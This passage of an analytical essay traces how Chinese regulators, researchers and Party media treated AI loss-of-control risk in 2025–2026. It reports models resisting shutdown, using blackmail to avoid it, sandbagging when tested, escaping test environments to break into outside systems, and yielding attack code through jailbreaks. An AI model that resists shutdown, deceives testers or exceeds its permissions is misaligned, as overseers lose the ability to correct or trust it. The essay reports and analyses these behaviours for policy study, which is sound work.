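So CAICT ranked a leak of customer data above a possible catastrophe. Whether that is reasonable depends on how one combines the criteria, and Concordia AI's summary does not include a formula. Suppose, using numbers invented purely for illustration, that in the next five years:

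- a serious chatbot leak has a 90 percent chance of happening and would do 1 unit of harm;
- loss of control over AGI has a 0.1 percent chance of happening and would do 10,000 units of harm.

Multiplying severity by likelihood gives an expected harm of 0.9 for the leak and 10 for loss of control, which reverses CAICT's order. With these severities, loss of control would rank above the leak unless its probability fell below about 1 in 11,000.

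A simple risk matrix that scores severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies them could give the opposite answer. If the leak scores 2 for severity and 5 for likelihood, its total is 10, while loss of control, with 5 for severity and 1 for likelihood, gets only 5. The five-point scale understates the difference in severity, because it treats the worst disaster imaginable as only two and a half times as bad as the leak.

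The third criterion could also restore CAICT's order. Multiplying the expected harms by invented maturity scores of 0.9 for chatbots and 0.05 for AGI gives 0.81 for the leak and 0.5 for loss of control. But CAICT presumably thinks loss of control is unlikely soon largely because AGI is immature, so this method would count that immaturity twice.

A better defence of the ranking is that it sets priorities for regulators rather than listing the worst dangers. Regulators can make companies fix chatbots that leak data now, but detailed rules for a technology that nobody has built might address the wrong problems. Although CAICT rated loss of control "medium-low", it also recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for it.

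CAICT's own testing followed the same priorities. The 15 coding models it examined came from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and non-experts could get working attack code from them in 32.7 percent of attempts. The models refused fewer than 40 percent of requests that used advanced tricks to get around their safeguards. CAICT could measure this danger on Chinese products already in use. It also observed that Chinese safety tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks.

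The premise that loss of control belongs to an immature technology is weak. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which like CAICT is a member of the Association, was already testing whether existing models would copy themselves, one part of the loss-of-control scenario. It gave AI agents a job, then created a surge in demand or cut their operating resources. More than half of the 21 models tested showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication". This suggests that some of the behaviour involved in loss of control can appear before AGI, though a tendency in a staged test is far from an escape that people cannot reverse.

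CAICT does not appear to have revised the ranking. Its next report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (January 2026), contains no list of priorities. It describes worrying behaviour in current American models. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, even after an explicit instruction to allow it. In another, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 84 percent of the time to avoid being shut down. Yet CAICT still places AI that exceeds human intelligence in the "distant future" (远期未来). In the short and medium term, it expects attention to go to fake content, explainable decisions, company management systems and industry-specific tests.

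The January report also lists "technological loss of control" (技术失控) with poor judgement and failures of value alignment as problems that models already bring, so the phrase probably has its broad meaning of technology that is hard to manage. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that the report's four authors came from CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, so the outlook may not be CAICT's alone. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes CAICT's testing plans for that year, which include coding models, smartphones and AI agents, with no sign of a new ranking.

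### Preparing for it anyway

Other experts drew more urgent conclusions that November. A group led by Zeng Yi and the University of Cambridge's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the World Internet Conference report that warned of risks to human survival. The group linked loss of control to the approach of superintelligence. It wanted countries to share early warnings and agree on emergency procedures, including suspending dangerous experiments and withdrawing models from use.

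*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, lists two CAICT staff members among its contributors. This is not a contradiction, since a person can think an event unlikely and still want an emergency plan for it. The group's statistics mostly concern nearer harms. Recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, and more than 60 percent of them involved robustness and digital security, human rights and privacy, or transparency and accountability. Those figures support the case for better regulation, but they are not evidence that superintelligence is close.

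Concordia AI tracked several specialists in security and law who took up AI loss of control in 2025. Li Yan, of a leading national security think tank, named two global dangers, loss of control over self-learning systems and strategic misjudgement between great powers. Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, wanted existential risk from AI on the national security agenda. These examples show that the concern had spread beyond computer scientists, but not how widely.

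The most drastic proposal came from Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who leads a group of scholars drafting a model AI law. Citing scientists' warnings about superintelligence, he argued that the State Council, China's cabinet, should be able to suspend the development or use of particular high-risk AI systems. He called this power a "safety valve" and wanted strict conditions on its use to prevent abuse. Such a power suits a severe but improbable danger because it places little burden on developers until the government uses it. But it would work only if officials recognised the danger in time, which a sudden leap of the kind TC260 described would make harder.

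Zhou thought the power would come after a comprehensive AI law, and he acknowledged that Chinese legal scholars disagreed about whether such a law was needed. The legislature had promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI in 2025. In October it added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law that supports research and better risk monitoring but imposes no new obligations on developers.

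## 2026: officials describe signs in existing AI systems

### Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he was attending in person for the first time. Until then, outsiders had known his fuller remarks on AI only from official summaries of Politburo study sessions. At one of these sessions, in January, he had warned about future technologies in general. In Shanghai he applied the word *shikong* (loss of control) to AI specifically. Rebecca Arcesati wrote in DigiChina's forum that she knew of no earlier occasion when he had done so.

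Xi told the authorities to pay close attention to "inherent and secondary" risks and said that AI should "always remain under human control", The Straits Times reported. "Inherent and secondary" matches TC260's inherent and derivative categories, and Arcesati took the wording as a hint that Xi might be worried about how developers design their models. Xiaomeng Lu was struck by how prominent safety was, since leaders had usually left it to the end of a speech or mentioned it in a catch-all phrase. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected tighter regulation, probably with more testing before companies release a model. None of the five specialists in the forum mentioned a timescale for the danger.

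Later official texts borrowed heavily from the speech. A July commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the third edition of TC260's Framework in September and a November essay in *Qiushi* itself all call, in the same words, for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI always remains under human control. Schaefer's summary of the speech includes nearly the same measures, so the wording almost certainly comes from Xi. But each text describes misbehaving models in its own way, which suggests that the writers did more than repeat Xi.

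### After the intrusion into Hugging Face

In mid-July, AI models that the American company OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI disclosed this after Xi's speech. The *Qiushi* website responded on 24 July with a commentary by Zhong Yan (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (roughly, "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"). Zhong wrote that something people had long feared had finally happened.

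Zhong explained the danger with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The AI has no malice, but it uses up more and more of the world's materials and energy to make them. Zhong argued that a capable system with enough tools could similarly take hundreds of small actions that lead to a result its designers never imagined, so making sure each instruction is safe would not be enough to make the whole task safe. This is close to Bengio and colleagues' argument about badly specified goals.

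Zhong quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of complete loss of control. Zhong also gave the opposing view of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who thinks that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong then wrote that more and more people see loss of control as a "real" risk and no longer as science fiction. This describes other people's opinions and falls short of the Party declaring the risk real, but Zhong clearly favours the view that it is.

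Zhong blamed American policy, arguing that the incident proved the United States leaves AI development to the market and pays little attention to safety. The European Union, in Zhong's view, regulates so strictly that it hinders innovation. One incident at one company is weak evidence for a claim about a whole country's policy, and it looked weaker in August, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment.

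Three weeks later, the state newspaper Guangming Daily published a calmer article by Cao (2026), *当AI开始“越界”，国际社会如何扎紧安全藩篱*, on the OpenAI case and similar disclosures by Anthropic and Meta. Cao also cited British government tests in which American models took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Shao Pengming of Shenzhen Technology University told Cao that AI's ability to act independently had crossed a new threshold while safety arrangements had fallen behind. He saw this as the issue, rather than whether AI had "suddenly lost control". He also worried that a government might mistake an AI's intrusion for a deliberate attack by another state.

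These two articles in Chinese state media included very short timelines, but attributed them to American technology executives. Zhong cited Elon Musk's prediction that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2030. Cao cited Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who sees a 60 percent chance that AI will be able to create its own successors without human help by the end of 2028. Cao added that people might then lose the chance to correct mistakes.

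### The third Framework

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September, at the opening of China's cybersecurity week. The first edition had treated runaway AI as a future possibility, and the second had added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. The preface to the third edition says AI "has already shown" a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn on their own and improve themselves recursively. It leaves open whether the technology will move beyond human foresight and control, but says the question calls for "attention and vigilance".

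A box on "unintended autonomous behaviour" then lists what existing models have reportedly done:

- Some carried on with a task after a user told them to shut down, and interfered with the shutdown.
- Some noticed that they were being tested, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.
- Some broke out of their test environment and entered real outside systems in order to get a better score.

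TC260 took these cases from industry reports and limited its claim to "individual models". It gave no figures for how often the behaviour occurs. It said the behaviour matters because people may find it harder to interrupt a system and can no longer be sure that a safety test measures what a model will do.

The box appears under inherent risks, in the part on models. The 2025 edition listed loss of control only among the derivative risks. TC260 now classes deception and refusal to stop as flaws in the model, and warns that a model insufficiently aligned during training may not properly absorb safety rules. It still lists escape from human control as a derivative risk that "may even" occur. In the new edition, TC260 also mentions that a model might obtain outside resources, the first step in the 2024 takeover scenario, just to finish an ordinary task.

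TC260 now uses *shikong* (loss of control) somewhat more narrowly. "Preventing loss of control" is still one of the five governing principles, but TC260's example is losing control over the behaviour of AI agents. An expert commentary on the previous edition had linked this principle to human survival. The new edition mentions survival under a different principle, last in a list of interests that call for prompt action when AI endangers them. TC260 also wants research into agreed norms for "catastrophic risks", but doesn't specify which risks it means.

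Agents receive far more space than takeover. In the Chinese text, an appendix of about nine pages covers agents, while all the derivative risks together take up about two pages. In its May guidelines, the CAC had already asked developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents.

The Framework is still voluntary. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, called it a "benchmark" that regulators may follow when supervising AI products.

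Officials explained the Framework to the public in fairly ordinary terms. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a technical official from the CAC listed poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components, the testing of safety guardrails, and data protection as gaps in current practice. No one in the report mentioned deception, refusal to shut down or loss of control, which the Framework also covers.

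In October, Hu Naying, deputy head of safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, wrote in Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026) that the year's incidents did not prove AI was "generally out of control", let alone conscious. She preferred to call the models' behavior "overstepping" (越界). She also noted that some of the tests were run without the safeguards that protect ordinary users, so the results did not directly measure the risk of everyday use.

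But in CAICT's own tests to reproduce the problem, some frontier models had exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under certain conditions. Hu described the present as a window in which the risk had not yet spread widely, and wanted independent testing of highly autonomous models before release. She did not revisit CAICT's 2025 ranking, and she was writing about current models, not AGI. Still, CAICT's tests reproduced an early form of loss of control, which makes it harder for CAICT to treat the risk as a problem only for later technology.

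### The November essay in *Qiushi*

The strongest official language of the year appeared on 16 November in the print edition of *Qiushi*. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on global AI governance, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models "already show signs of escaping human constraints". Qing Yuan also wrote that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and that this could even threaten human survival.

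Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The wording supports his assessment. TC260's box describes faults in individual models, and its preface leaves the outcome open, whereas Qing describes the present signs, the mechanism and the worst outcome together. However, Qing gives no date or probability and states only the signs as fact, writing that divergent goals and a threat to survival "may" follow.

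Qing's remark is also a single sentence in a long essay. It comes after mentions of deepfakes of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, although Qing introduced it as "even more alarming" than these. Most of the rest of the essay is about the gap between rich and poor countries, the slow pace of international negotiations and American export controls.

Qing proposed a mild remedy for a danger of that size. Because trust between the great powers is low, countries would begin by cooperating on "low-sensitivity" subjects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, and move on to harder ones later. Qing lists joint risk assessment among the areas where rivalry has blocked cooperation. Such assessment would help countries judge whether a model was escaping control, but starting with the less sensitive subjects would delay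 it. The delay makes sense if the worst outcome is many years away. It is hard to reconcile with a belief that an intelligence explosion is near, unless Qing thought nothing faster was politically possible, as the essay suggests.

### Innovation first

All of these authors wanted AI development to continue. Zhong wrote that the answer was certainly not to refuse to develop or use AI. Xiao Qian, a deputy dean of Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, told Cao that in the AI age "not developing is itself the greatest insecurity". She added that a serious accident could destroy public trust and so hold the industry back. TC260 called innovation and development the "first priority" and allowed for mistakes through regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new technology under supervision and looser rules.

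Warnings from America tested this position in September. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" and said it would need China's cooperation. The Global Times, a state newspaper, attacked Anthropic's calls for a slowdown as a "Cold War" tactic. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies because it regards AI as a core part of its sovereignty, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Su is an outside analyst, but Beijing's statements are consistent with his view. Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that Beijing supported a UN-led framework and said no country or company could solve the problem alone.

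Chinese officials could believe the risk is real and still reject the proposal, because a pause would have come from the companies that were ahead and could have held China in second place. China's security services also had a more immediate worry about the same companies. On 13 September, the day before the Framework came out, State Security Minister Chen Yixin warned that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. That concern is an argument for catching up with the American companies.

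Triolo, a China specialist at the Asia Society, expected the Chinese and US governments to hold their first real discussion of guardrails for frontier models in September, the month of a planned summit between Xi and Donald Trump.

### Scientists and laboratories

Chinese safety researchers were more visible at the July conference than a year earlier. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes two groups with different strengths. In Shanghai, Zhou Bowen's laboratory builds the technical infrastructure for testing models and agents. At the conference, Zhou presented a single testing process that covers a model's capabilities, safety and tool use and continues after release. In Beijing, Zeng Yi's institute and Tsinghua work on defining which risks to test for. Zeng's group has included catastrophic and existential risks in a set of tests called ForesightSafety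 Bench.

Triolo found that thinking had changed a lot in a year. He reported a leading safety researcher's joke that Xi's safety remarks "could have been written by me". But he saw little evidence that Zhou's laboratory has the legal power to inspect another company's model before release, or that its findings affect what regulators approve. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it would be testing its competitors' models.

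The companies were much less interested in loss of control. Graylin, who also attended the conference, reported that it was "largely absent" from the priorities of Chinese laboratories, which treated safety as a matter of complying with government rules they already found burdensome. Several of the people he spoke to, who wanted American chips, argued that US restrictions on them make AI less safe because a company short of computing power will cut back on testing.

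Graylin found that the laboratories define AGI as a system "smart enough to do human work" and regard it as one long-term goal among several. People who think of AGI this way have less reason to expect a sudden loss of control than those who expect it to lead quickly to superintelligence. But some of the laboratories, including Zhipu, are pursuing the self-improvement that TC260 flagged in its preface.

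### How to read the officials

Foreign specialists disagree about what the change in official language means. Arcesati, Lu and Graylin all gave their views before the third Framework and the *Qiushi* essay appeared, so readers can fairly test their doubts against the two texts.

Arcesati doubted that China's leaders were worried about misaligned AI in the sense that safety researchers use. She noted that another *Qiushi* essay, published the day before Xi's speech, seemed to treat human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. Later texts partly address her doubt. TC260 wrote about insufficient alignment and models that deceive their testers, and Qing wrote about AI developing goals of its own. Official bodies therefore now discuss misalignment in Chinese, for Chinese readers. This does not show that Xi has the same idea in mind, since neither TC260 nor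 an essayist in a Party journal speaks for him personally.

Lu argued that officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and that this became harder as those models approached the frontier. She left open whether the new concern was strategic. The timing gives her explanation some support, because OpenAI disclosed the intrusion into Hugging Face only after Xi had spoken. The intrusion therefore cannot explain his speech, but China's progress might. The intrusion probably does explain much of the Framework's box, which describes a similar case. The *Qiushi* essay is harder to dismiss as a performance for foreigners, because it appeared in a journal that Party officials read. But its subject is diplomacy, and its warning also supports its argument for an international system in which China has a larger role.

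Graylin's doubts have held up best. His contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" still meant security and control of information in practice, and he expected proposals about loss of control to get little support. His account is hard to check because he did not name these contacts, but people speaking privately have less reason to repeat official phrases. The third Framework shows that regulators' written concerns now extend beyond content, but it does not require any company to test for deception or resistance to shutdown. Hu acknowledged in Xinhua that China's methods for evaluating dangerous autonomous abilities and monitoring models after release still needed work.
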